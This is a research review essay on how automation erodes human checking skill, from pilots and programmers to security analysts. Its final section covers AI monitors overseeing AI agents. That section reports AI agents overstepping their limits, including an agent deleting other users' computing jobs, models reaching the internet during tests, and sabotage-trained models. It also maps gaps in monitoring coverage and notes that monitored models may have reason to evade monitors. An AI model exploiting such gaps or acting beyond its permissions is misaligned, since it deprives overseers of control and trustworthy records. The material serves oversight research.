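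*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) found manual control more fragile. In the study, 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand in a simulator, using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make relatively few landings, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. How recently pilots had practised predicted their performance better than their total flying experience did, which supports rules requiring recent practice. The Polish researchers, in their published reply to van de Sande and colleagues, cited this study as showing an effect similar to the one they had found.

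Both findings can be true. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured small deviations in a much larger group, so they could detect a loss of precision in pilots who could still land the aircraft. But neither study tested the same pilots before and after years of automation. Long-haul pilots differ from short-haul pilots in other ways, including the aircraft they fly, so lack of practice may not explain the whole gap.

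Checking an AI's verdict is more like the thinking tasks in flying than the manual ones. An analyst has to keep track of what is happening on a network, decide where to look next and notice when a source of evidence has failed. If Casner's results carry over, an analyst could still operate the tools fluently while getting worse at judging what the evidence means. Casner and colleagues also thought pilots kept these skills better if they stayed mentally engaged while the automation flew. The same may be true of analysts who form their own view of a case before reading the AI's.

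### People who never learn the skill

Beginners have no skill to lose, so testing them before and after they use AI can't show whether it kept them from learning. Randomised experiments can show this by comparing them with similar beginners who did the work themselves, and such experiments exist.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 programmers, mostly junior engineers, who had all used Python weekly for at least a year. They had to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them, and then take a quiz. Some had an AI assistant for the tasks and the others wrote the code by hand.

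In an experiment run by Anthropic researchers, participants who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for the others. The result is inconvenient for Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools. The AI group learned less without clearly saving time, since it finished only about two minutes sooner and that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, which involves recognising that code is wrong and explaining why, as people must do when they supervise an AI programmer.

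People may learn to check partly by making mistakes. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* reports that the group without AI ran into many more errors specific to the Trio library, which apparently helped them understand how it worked. An assistant that writes correct code removes those errors and the chance to learn what causes them. Security analysts may learn in a similar way when they spend half an hour investigating an alert that turns out to come from a colleague's scheduled backup.

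Scores seem to depend a lot on how people used the assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that participants who asked the AI conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, close to the average without AI, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But participants chose their own approach, and those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or more able. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that telling everyone to ask better questions would close the gap.

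Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz straight after the tasks, so their experiment can't show how long the difference lasts. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested 55 participants immediately and again after 48 hours. In the second test, 65% of those who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of code they had submitted, compared with 45% of those who had used it. Only one of the 26 unaided participants could recall nothing, compared with 12 of the 29 in the AI group. The unaided group spent almost twice as long on one task, however, which may explain some of the difference. Shen and Tamkin's groups took about equally long, so time is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

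AI doesn't always reduce learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews the experiments and finds effects on unaided performance that range from clearly negative to clearly positive. In the largest trial it describes, about 1,000 secondary-school students practised mathematics. Those who could get answers from GPT-4 did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints and withheld solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss in the exam. The versions were assigned at random, so this is better evidence that the tool's design matters than Shen and Tamkin's comparison between types of user.

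Another experiment in Fan's review, with 211 participants, found that people with access to an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a later unaided test. Most of the gain was still there a week later, and it came mainly from people who asked for explanations. Those who had the assistant write text for them lost their advantage once they no longer had it. In medicine, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. With only six endoscopists, though, one or two talented trainees could have produced the difference.

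AI triage usually resembles the versions that give answers. When the AI labels a case "harmless" and explains why, the analyst has nothing to work out, and when it closes a case alone, the analyst has nothing to learn from. However, Fan warns that the experiments are too small and too specific to show how AI is affecting skills across a whole population. Most of them follow students for hours or weeks, while an analyst's apprenticeship lasts years.

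Managers may not notice if newcomers are learning less, because work done with AI can look equally good either way. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) argues that two competitive programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work even if one has used AI to practise more and the other has used it to avoid practising. Yao followed 10,419 users of an online contest site from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to the entry lists of major competitions that forbid AI and supervise contestants in person. The patterns suggest that qualifying for these competitions distinguished the two kinds of user, which the unsupervised site alone could not do.

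*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2023) is a case study of an accounting firm whose employees had relied for years on software to automate parts of their work. As they came to rely on it more, they paid less attention to what it was doing, did less to maintain their own competence and assessed its output less carefully, and each of these made them more dependent on it. They remained responsible for work they no longer properly understood, and both employees and managers could fail to acknowledge the loss of skill.

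Of these examples, this is the closest to a team that triages alerts, because the staff were professionals doing their ordinary work over a long period. But it is a single case, reconstructed afterwards, with no comparison firm. It explains how complacency and deskilling can reinforce each other, but not how often they do or how much skill people lose.

### What is known about security analysts

There is very little evidence on security analysts beyond surveys. In September 2026 Swimlane, which sells automation to security teams, published a survey of 500 people in which 24% said that AI limited their skill-building and 92% were confident that they would spot a wrong recommendation. Swimlane has an interest in the 92% figure, because its customers want to believe that their staff can catch the product's mistakes. The 24% figure is less flattering to a vendor, so there is less reason to suspect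 a commercial slant, but it is still based on respondents' impressions rather than a measured change in skill.

If everyone answered both questions, at least 16% of respondents said both that AI was limiting their skill-building and that they would notice its errors. These answers are in tension, but both could be true, since experienced people might feel that they have stopped improving and still be good enough to check the AI's work. This overlap means that at least two-thirds of those who saw a problem with their own development did not think it affected their ability to oversee the AI.

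Confidence of this kind is weak evidence, because it didn't track accuracy in the Cloud Security Alliance's study and analysts rarely learn which errors they have missed.

People also find it hard to judge how well they would do without the AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. They did worse once the AI was gone than their results with it suggested. In the last round, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The people who asked may have been weaker solvers from the start, so this gap doesn't prove that the AI harmed them. But an analyst who judges their own skill by their AI-assisted tickets could easily overestimate it in the same way.

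The answers of the other 76% in Swimlane's survey are no more informative. Some may be learning as much as ever, while others may have lost practice without noticing, as happened at the accounting firm. The question also means different things to different respondents. A junior analyst who says that AI limits skill-building may never have investigated a phishing email from start to finish, whereas a senior one may have done so thousands of times and be glad to stop.

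Junior analysts are the greater concern. In many SOCs they are the first to open reported emails, the work AI triage takes over most readily. Fan cites early studies that found declines in junior hiring at companies that adopt AI. Those studies are not about security teams, but if the same thing happens there, fewer people will enter the profession, and those who do will get less practice at telling an attack from ordinary activity.

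The harm would take years to appear. Many of the people who now check AI verdicts in SOCs learned the job by investigating alerts themselves, as did most of the analysts researchers have tested so far. Like the operators in Bainbridge's plants, they acquired their skills before the automation arrived. Tests of how well they catch the AI's mistakes may therefore overestimate how well their successors will do.

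## Is a weaker human check acceptable if the AI is more accurate?

A weaker human check is sometimes acceptable, because a more accurate AI can leave fewer errors overall even if people catch almost none of its mistakes. It depends on how accurate AI triage is in practice and what happens when it stops working.

### The case for accepting it

Human checks already miss many attacks. Unaided analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial missed nearly one attack in five. The teams in the Ponemon survey averaged seven people and investigated only 37% of their alerts, according to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026). If they picked those alerts at random and recognised 88% of the attacks among them, they would catch about a third of all attacks. If an AI instead screened every alert, missed 40% of the attacks and flagged few enough alerts for the team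 to investigate them all, the same analysts would catch 53%. Real teams don't pick alerts at random, so the first estimate is too low, but even a fairly poor AI could improve on a check that covers so few alerts.

The errors that human reviewers add can also cancel out the ones they correct. At the rates in the phishing trial, if an agent flagged 80 of 100 attacks, analysts who saw its verdicts would catch about 11 of the 20 it missed but dismiss about 10 of the 80 it flagged. In the trial, these analysts also called 16% of harmless emails malicious, compared with 5% for the agent. They would have made about half as many errors if they had copied every verdict.

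If the AI improves enough, the improvement can outweigh everything people contribute. When people catch a share g of the attacks missed by an AI with hit rate R, the share that gets past both is

(1 − R) × (1 − g)

A more accurate AI can let through fewer attacks even with a weaker human check. If an AI detects 80% of attacks and people catch 54% of its misses, as those analysts did, 9.2% of attacks get through. An AI that detects 97% lets through 3% without any human check. The Swedish mammography trial gives this argument some support, since radiologists found more cancers even though most scans no longer had a second reader.

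In *SIR-Bench*, an agent built by Amazon Web Services caught 97% of 475 simulated attacks, missing 14, and rejected 73% of 319 false alarms. That gives a d′ of about 2.5, compared with about 2.1 for the best of the human figures the paper cites. But the human figures come from analysts' everyday work under time pressure, not from the same cases, and Amazon built both the agent and the test.

### How often language models miss attacks

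Some other recent results are much worse. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a 200-person company, modelled on what Google has published about its infrastructure, and injected attacks into it. Detection software raised alerts, and a language model decided which ones to close. Google's Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 32.7 a day to 3.3, and a cheaper Gemini model cut them to 2.7. But of 59 alerts in which part of an attack was visible to the model, Gemini 4 closed 21 (36%) and the cheaper model closed 31 (53%).

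One attack can raise several alerts, so closing an alert doesn't always mean losing the attack. Canale therefore also counted the attacks that had no open alert left. Of the 39 attacks the detection software had found, there were 12 with Gemini 4 and 17 with the cheaper model, although the queue would have looked much better to an analyst than before.

The losses shrank when Canale limited what the model could close. In a redesigned system, the riskiest alerts went straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only if it reported at least 90% confidence. The software also spread evidence of an attack across related accounts and devices, so closing one alert usually left another open. In three simulated periods, only 25 of 127 detected attacks depended on the model's verdict. The model lost none of those 25, but it lost four attacks in three new simulated periods.

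*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* found that changing an AI system's design can greatly reduce the number of attacks it misses, even when the model stays the same. Its test replays four days of recorded network activity, and the AI has to search the logs before it dismisses or escalates each of 1,247 alerts. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 missed between 40% and 70% of the 225 attack alerts under five common ways of organising its reasoning, but 3.1% under a new design called AIDA.

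The five earlier designs often treated an empty search as a sign of safety. One of them dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. In AIDA, one instance of the model proposes a verdict, a second challenges it and a third decides. The third can dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or the search was thorough enough to justify doing so. AIDA made an average of 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one.

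The 3.1% may not hold for quieter attacks, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of noisy web scanning. AIDA missed four of the other five, though five alerts are too few to estimate a rate.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) also reports few missed attacks, but each model received a recording of the relevant network traffic, so it didn't have to work out where to look. GPT-5 identified 52 of 55 attacks and rejected all 80 false alarms.

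*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) compared models with and without a structured search. Models given only the alert and a summary labelled every malicious case harmless. With a set workflow for searching the logs, GPT-5-mini labelled every malicious case correctly but every harmless one "uncertain". Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* points out that, in real use, a person would have to review every false alarm. The labels separated the two groups perfectly, but the test covered only one attack scenario, so no team could safely close all its "uncertain" cases on that evidence.

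| System | Attacks missed | False alarms passed to people | Evidence available to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 in the simulated company, without limits | 21 of 59 alerts | About 10% | Up to 25 events behind each alert |
| Five common designs with GPT-4.1 | 40–70% of 225 alerts | Up to about 7% | Whatever it found in the logs |
| AIDA with GPT-4.1 | 7 of 225 alerts | About 1% | Whatever it found in the logs |
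| Amazon's agent | 14 of 475 cases | 27% | Whatever it found in a test cloud account |
| GPT-5 with the traffic supplied | 3 of 55 alerts | None of 80 | The relevant traffic recording |
| GPT-5-mini with a set workflow | None | All | Results of a structured log search |

Much of the spread seems to come from whether the AI sees the decisive evidence and how much evidence it needs before closing a case. Newer models help but don't guarantee accurate triage. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points in a public SOC exercise, but the exercise scores answers about an attack that has already been discovered, and its material may have been in the model's training data. Gemini 4, among the strongest public models, still closed more than a third of the attack alerts in Canale's test, though Canale ran it on a low-effort setting.

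Training can also make a model too willing to close cases. Canale trained a small model with rewards that made closing a case worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack was below 40%. A SOC that considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm should close a case only when that chance is below about 0.1%. Before this stage of training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts for attack types it had never seen. Afterwards, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of these alerts across six runs. Canale suspects the rewards caused the increase but couldn't test this directly.

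Attacks made up between 18% and 60% of the alerts in most of these tests, far more than in a real SOC, so the tests understate how much work false alarms would create. At the false-alarm rate of Amazon's agent, a team with 100 harmless alerts a day would still have to investigate 27 of them, which would take about 20 hours. If managers set the agent to flag fewer alerts to save that time, it would miss more attacks. None of the tests gave people the same cases, so they don't establish that the AI is more accurate than the analysts whose checking it would replace.

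### How a better AI leaves people less prepared

In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) argue that if the AI is more accurate, a sensible organisation will keep less human skill and may be very vulnerable when the AI fails. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They base their argument on a mathematical model with illustrative numbers, not on measurements of any organisation.

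They call the AI the checker and assume that people and the checker have independent evidence about each case. In that situation the squares of d′ add up:

d′² = baseline + human skill + checker

The baseline, 0.25, represents what people can detect without special training. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%, the share of errors detected is

detection rate = Φ(d′ − 1.645)

Under these formulas, an extra unit of human skill improves detection less when the checker is stronger. With the weakest checker in the illustration, which contributes 2.25, giving untrained people one unit of skill raises detection from 47% to 59%. With the strongest, which contributes 16, it raises detection from 99.1% to 99.4%. If the checker fails and contributes nothing, it raises detection from 13% to 30%. Skill is therefore still valuable when a strong checker fails, but most of the time the checker is working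 and the organisation is paying for skill that barely improves detection.

In the model, people lose 15% of their skill each period unless practice or training replaces it. Practice means leaving people some routine work that the AI could do faster. The organisation knows that skills fade and chooses the mix that minimises its total costs, including the harm from missed errors. When a better checker arrives, some of the practice now costs more than it saves, so the organisation cuts it even if nobody is complacent.

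The table shows where three organisations end up after their checkers have worked without interruption for a long time.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | None | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The drop to 21.5% is a model output and depends on several assumptions besides independent evidence and the rate at which skills fade:

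- The checker is out of action 20% of the time. Failures last about eight periods on average, and working spells about 33.
- Everyone notices a failure at once. The organisation starts rebuilding skill immediately, and the new skill counts from the next period.
- Errors are equally common whether or not the checker works, and nobody times them to coincide with a failure.
- People make full use of the checker's evidence, so automation bias plays no part.
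- The organisation bears all the harm from missed errors. If it bore only 30%, detection with the middle checker would start at 23% in a failure instead of 50%.

Gan and Gan don't say how long a period is, so the 15% loss could happen in a month or over several years. We can't work out the length from the colonoscopy and pilot studies. If experienced analysts lose skill very slowly, or can recover it with cheap training, the danger is smaller than the table suggests.

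The result reverses if a better checker makes human skill more valuable. In the model, this can happen only if the false-alarm limit is stricter than about 2.3% and people and the checker together detect fewer than half of the errors. Under such a strict limit, weak evidence rarely reaches the threshold, so stronger evidence from either people or the checker can make additional evidence from the other more useful. Even under that limit, a better checker still reduces investment in skill if it could detect at least half of the errors without specialist help. AIDA wrongly escalated only about 1% of harmless alerts, which is within the strict range, but it caught too many attacks for the reversal to apply.

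Some real tools may differ from the checker in the model. For example, an assistant that gathers evidence only an expert can interpret makes expertise more useful. The argument also depends on people contributing while the checker is working. If they served only as a backup, a better checker wouldn't by itself make their skill less valuable.

### Fewer errors on average or a guaranteed minimum

On average, an organisation still misses the fewest errors with the strongest AI checker. Over a long simulated history, it misses 8.8% of errors with the strongest checker and 15.0% with the weakest. During failures, however, it misses more with the strongest checker (41.3%) than with the weakest (23.0%). An organisation that only wants the fewest errors in total is better off with the stronger AI, even though its staff will be less prepared.

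That advice depends on when errors occur. A rough calculation from those averages suggests that the advantage disappears if about 40% of errors occur during AI failures instead of 20%, with skill levels unchanged. An attacker who knew a SOC's AI was down could cause such a shift, as could a faulty software update that disabled the AI and introduced errors at the same time.

An organisation that minimises its expected loss gives little weight to a rare failure of its AI checker, however badly people would perform during it. A guaranteed minimum level of human skill applies whenever the failure happens. Gan and Gan consider a rule that people must be able to detect at least half of the errors if the checker stops working. With either of the two weaker checkers, the organisation already keeps enough skill to meet the rule. With the strongest, meeting it raises total cost by 15%, from 0.701 to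 0.807 per period in the model's units, which is still well below the middle checker's 1.203.

With a minimum, the organisation also doesn't have to estimate how likely a rare failure is. American nuclear regulation has a similar rule, which requires a reactor operator to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to keep an active licence.

A promise to retrain people after the AI fails doesn't meet such a requirement. Suppose that the minimum requires one unit of skill, people lose 10% each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. The team must make the first decision and the next three with the skill it already has. If it starts with exactly one unit, it will have 0.729 by the fourth decision. To stay above the minimum throughout, it needs to start with

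1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.372

or 37% more than the minimum. It can start with less if some training is already under way, or if working without the AI restores skill quickly. With the 15% loss used in the main illustration, it would need 1.63.

People can also lower their threshold while the AI is down. If the organisation with the strongest checker accepts a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, its initial detection rate rises from 21.5% to 50.6% without any gain in skill. However, the model covers only whether people can recognise an error, not how long they take, and a SOC may not have enough analyst time for this. When a triage system fails, the alerts it would have closed return to analysts who may already have a backlog, and a lower threshold would send more harmless cases on for further investigation.

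### Testing people with and without the AI

An organisation can measure much of this itself. Gan and Gan propose testing the same people on new cases, including seeded errors, with and without the checker, then scoring the checker alone. In their middle example, people have a d′ of 1.645 alone and 2.993 with the checker. The squares are 2.71 and 8.96, so the checker adds 6.25 to d′². If the checker's own d′² is also 6.25, people are using all its evidence. If it is higher, they may be deferring to the checker or relying on the same evidence it uses. A checker that gives only a pass or fail also leaves out some of its evidence.

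Microsoft's phishing trial provides most of the figures for such a comparison, although different people worked with and without the agent. Across all 25 emails, d′ was about 1.3 for unaided analysts, 1.9 for aided analysts and 2.5 for the agent alone. Measured in d′ squared, aided analysts scored about 1.9 higher than unaided ones, while the agent could have added 6.2. The yes-or-no verdicts and the use of group averages probably exaggerate this shortfall. Still, the aided analysts did worse than the agent alone, so they can't have combined its evidence with their own very well.

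These tests need many cases. With 100 errors and 100 harmless cases, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25. That is precise enough to show whether a team is far below a demanding minimum, but not to detect the skill the team loses in a single period.

### Silent failures, shared errors and work that can't wait

The reserve of human skill helps only if somebody knows that the AI has failed. Some failures are obvious, as when Claude Fable 5 refused to complete 5 of 93 defensive runs in *Beyond Success Rate*. A SOC could pass such cases straight to an analyst. But when the AI fails silently, it keeps closing cases and nobody knows to step in. If a log source stopped recording, for example, the AI's searches would find nothing, and the five common designs dismissed most attacks when their searches came back empty.

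New kinds of attack can also cause failures that go unnoticed. Canale's redesigned system found 88% of attacks of the types used to tune its detection rules, but only 17% of the types left out. Most of that drop came from steps before the language model, and analysts would have seen no sign of it in the queue. Nobody starts retraining until a test or an incident reveals the failure. Gan and Gan recommend regularly retesting the checker on new cases from current work.

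People also add little if they make the same mistakes as the AI. The five designs in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* used the same model but missed partly different attacks. At least one design escalated each of 199 of the 225 attack alerts, and all five missed the other 26. If their misses had been independent, all five would have missed only about nine. In the British mammography study, readers working unaided found 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, so human and machine errors can differ a good deal. But for three of AIDA's seven misses, the log line was identical to one produced by harmless activity. An analyst who saw only that line couldn't have told the attack from the harmless activity either, even with more practice.

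If the work can wait until the AI is running again, the organisation may need little or no human reserve. A screening clinic could put off reading mammograms for a few days. A company could quarantine reported emails, though this would delay some legitimate ones. A SOC facing an intrusion has much less time. The attacker at the supercomputing centre was downloading files two minutes after connecting, and a SOC can't shut down every system it protects whenever its triage AI is unavailable.

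A weaker human check seems acceptable for reported emails if the company can hold the messages during an outage and keeps testing the agent on new attacks. It is much harder to justify for network intrusions, where a failure may go unnoticed and an intruder can do damage before anyone has time to retrain.

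## What changes when the AI being checked is itself overseeing other AI?

When one AI system monitors another, people mostly see what the monitor passes on and may never look at the original work. The pressures that weaken human checking in hospitals and security teams still apply, and AI monitors seem to tend to accept false reassurance too. Misses are also harder to discover, because there is often no equivalent of a cancer registry to reveal them.

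### What developers have disclosed

In the basic scheme, an AI agent does a task by running commands and editing files, and leaves a record of its steps. An AI monitor reads the record and flags anything suspicious. People then read the flagged records and, in the full version of the scheme, a sample of the records the monitor cleared. This human review is what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, because the agent has usually finished before anyone reads its record.

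Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of AI this way. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blog's account of the company's report, gives the share of each kind of traffic that the monitors read.

| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share the monitor reads |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning output from common agent software | Claude Opus 4.6 | All |
| Reasoning output with signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% |
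| Commands with possible real effects, from common coding agents | Claude Opus 4.8 | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage removes false alarms and leaves about 50 records a week for researchers to read. It probably removes a lot. Earlier in 2026, an AI supervisor at Anthropic was flagging roughly 10,000 items a week, according to the newsletter Savvy Monk. If the volume is still similar, researchers see about one flag in 200. The rud.is account doesn't mention people regularly sampling the records that the monitors cleared. Without such a sample, researchers would learn about false alarms but very little about misses.

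For people to catch a harmful action, every stage has to work. If the action appears in one record and the stages fail independently, the chance is

share read × monitor's hit rate × share of true flags the filter keeps × human reader's hit rate

If each of the last three is 90%, people would catch about 18% of harmful actions in traffic the monitor samples at 25%, and about 0.15% in traffic it samples at 0.2%. A human reader who never made a mistake would raise those figures only to 20% and 0.16%. According to rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

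OpenAI has described a similar system. IT Brief UK reports that over five months the system monitored tens of millions of records of internal coding work, and that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to safety and security staff. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. Comparing the monitor with employee reports is useful, but it can't reveal problems that both missed.

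Human readers can add a lot to such a system. In an Anthropic exercise with three models trained to commit sabotage, the automated auditor identified one on its own, and people found the other two by reading flagged transcripts, according to Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Proves It Can Catch AI Saboteurs* (2026).

However, people can't review what the system doesn't record. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting at Anthropic switched off the filters against biological misuse for contractors who were rating its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the same setting stopped the system from logging flagged exchanges or sending them for review. Anyone watching the review queue would have seen nothing from this traffic, and could have taken that as a sign that there was no misuse. Anthropic later searched the stored transcripts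 and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

In another case that rud.is describes, an agent deleted a large number of computing jobs, and Anthropic learned of it only because the jobs were gone. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

A gap in coverage can also undermine a deliberate search. Anthropic searched transcripts for cases in which models under test had reached the internet, but missed a set that contained an incident from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 153,000 hours.

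The wider search found all four known incidents again, but that result is statistically compatible with a true hit rate as low as about 47%. Anthropic also designed the search after learning what those incidents looked like.

### What happens when agents ask for permission

Some people oversee agents more directly, by approving actions before they happen. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can pause and ask the user before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and a later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. Users are more selective about plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude shows them before it starts work. But a plan is easier to have an opinion about, and many users probably reject one because they wanted something different rather than because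 they spotted a danger.

Experienced users give agents more freedom. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions that share is above 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, which draws on a study by Anthropic. Some of this rise may come from users changing a default setting they never liked, according to Anthropic's own text, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It could also reflect complacency, but experienced users interrupt the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for new users, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. They may be replacing approval of each step with looser monitoring.

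Anthropic also ran a test with seeded errors to measure whether people would notice a harmful command, which approval rates can't show. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no real effect. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. The table is calculated from Anthropic's published totals.

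| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 89%. For layered oversight, how much their mistakes overlap matters more than either rate. Testers blocked 15% of the commands that auto mode also blocked, but only 5% (six of 116) of those it allowed. If the two had made unrelated mistakes, testers would have blocked about 16 of those 116. Adding a tester after auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

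Anthropic doesn't state how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, one that looked innocent to everyone could explain much of the overlap. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so they probably cared less than people working on their own files would. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better. So 13.6% is a poor estimate of how well developers protect their own systems, but it does show how little a permission request protects when the person answering has no strong reason to read it.

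Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of that drop may have occurred because the testers who reached 50 requests were clicking quickly from the start. But the drop is also consistent with approval fatigue, and auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In the paper's illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted environment and needed no approval. A second AI agent reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

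A user who would have faced 720 requests now sees three, each much more likely to matter. The research on rare targets suggests that people will judge those three more carefully. The 713 approved actions are the cleared cases, which can run without a user looking at them first. On artificial test cases, the reviewing agent caught 90% of actions in which Codex went beyond what the user wanted and 99% of those in which an attacker's hidden instructions had misled Codex.

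### Programmers who missed silent defects

Checking a finished piece of work is harder than checking a permission request, which covers one command. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do it. The study gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed an automated check, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the check but broke one of the task's requirements.

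The silent defects most closely resemble records that an AI monitor has cleared, because an automated check had already passed the code. The participants knew that the check covered only basic functions, but they still fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

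In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required check and accept the result. One task was to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this error, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

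| How far the check went | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required automated check | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as asking the agent to look again | 23 |
| Tested a plausible problem, but not the real one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a relevant test | 26 |
| Fixed it by reading and editing the code | 2 |

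Most of the failures came from checks that could not have exposed the defect. This problem differs from inattention, and an activity log would not reveal it, because a person running useless tests looks busy. Participants who fixed the defect averaged 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who didn't, and spent a larger share of that time not typing.

Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the results suggest that long experience supervising agents doesn't replace knowing how to do the work.

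A visible failure made people more careful for a short time at most. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive.

The study can't show that working with an agent made people worse at finding defects, since nobody checked the same code without one. Depending on the task, between 8% and 75% of people found the defect. But two of every three tasks contained a defect, a far higher rate than a reviewer of cleared records would see, so people would probably find a smaller share of defects in ordinary review work.

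### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that an agent erodes its user's oversight by producing more material than the user can follow. The user begins to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan says or that code is right if it passes its tests. The user also loses practice, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators. If developers then train the agent on users' approvals, they reward whatever a tired person lets through. The agent might learn to write confident summaries and simple-looking plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next round of checking worse.

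The first part has good support. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who used these shortcuts, and some of Dissanayake's participants relied on the passing check in the same way. The evidence for lost skill is less direct, coming mostly from older research on automation and from studies of people who had AI write or think for them. Someone who reads agents' records all day is also still practising a skill, though a different one.

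Practice with feedback may improve oversight. Dissanayake's participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. This may partly be because they learned to expect traps. Still, the improvement is hard to reconcile with the claim that overseeing itself makes people worse at it, at least over a single session. The result may be different for people who never find out what they missed.

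The training loop is an inference, which Mitchell and colleagues call "potential". They cite research in which users preferred flattering models, which makes the loop plausible, but no measured case of an agent becoming harder to oversee because a developer had trained it on careless approvals. Developers do worry about a related problem, in which monitoring a model during training gives it a reason to evade the monitor. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for watching models during training that the company modified to avoid this.

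Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a result for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. The evidence on adaptation is mixed. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often, which looks like learning, but experience with agents didn't help anyone find a silent defect.

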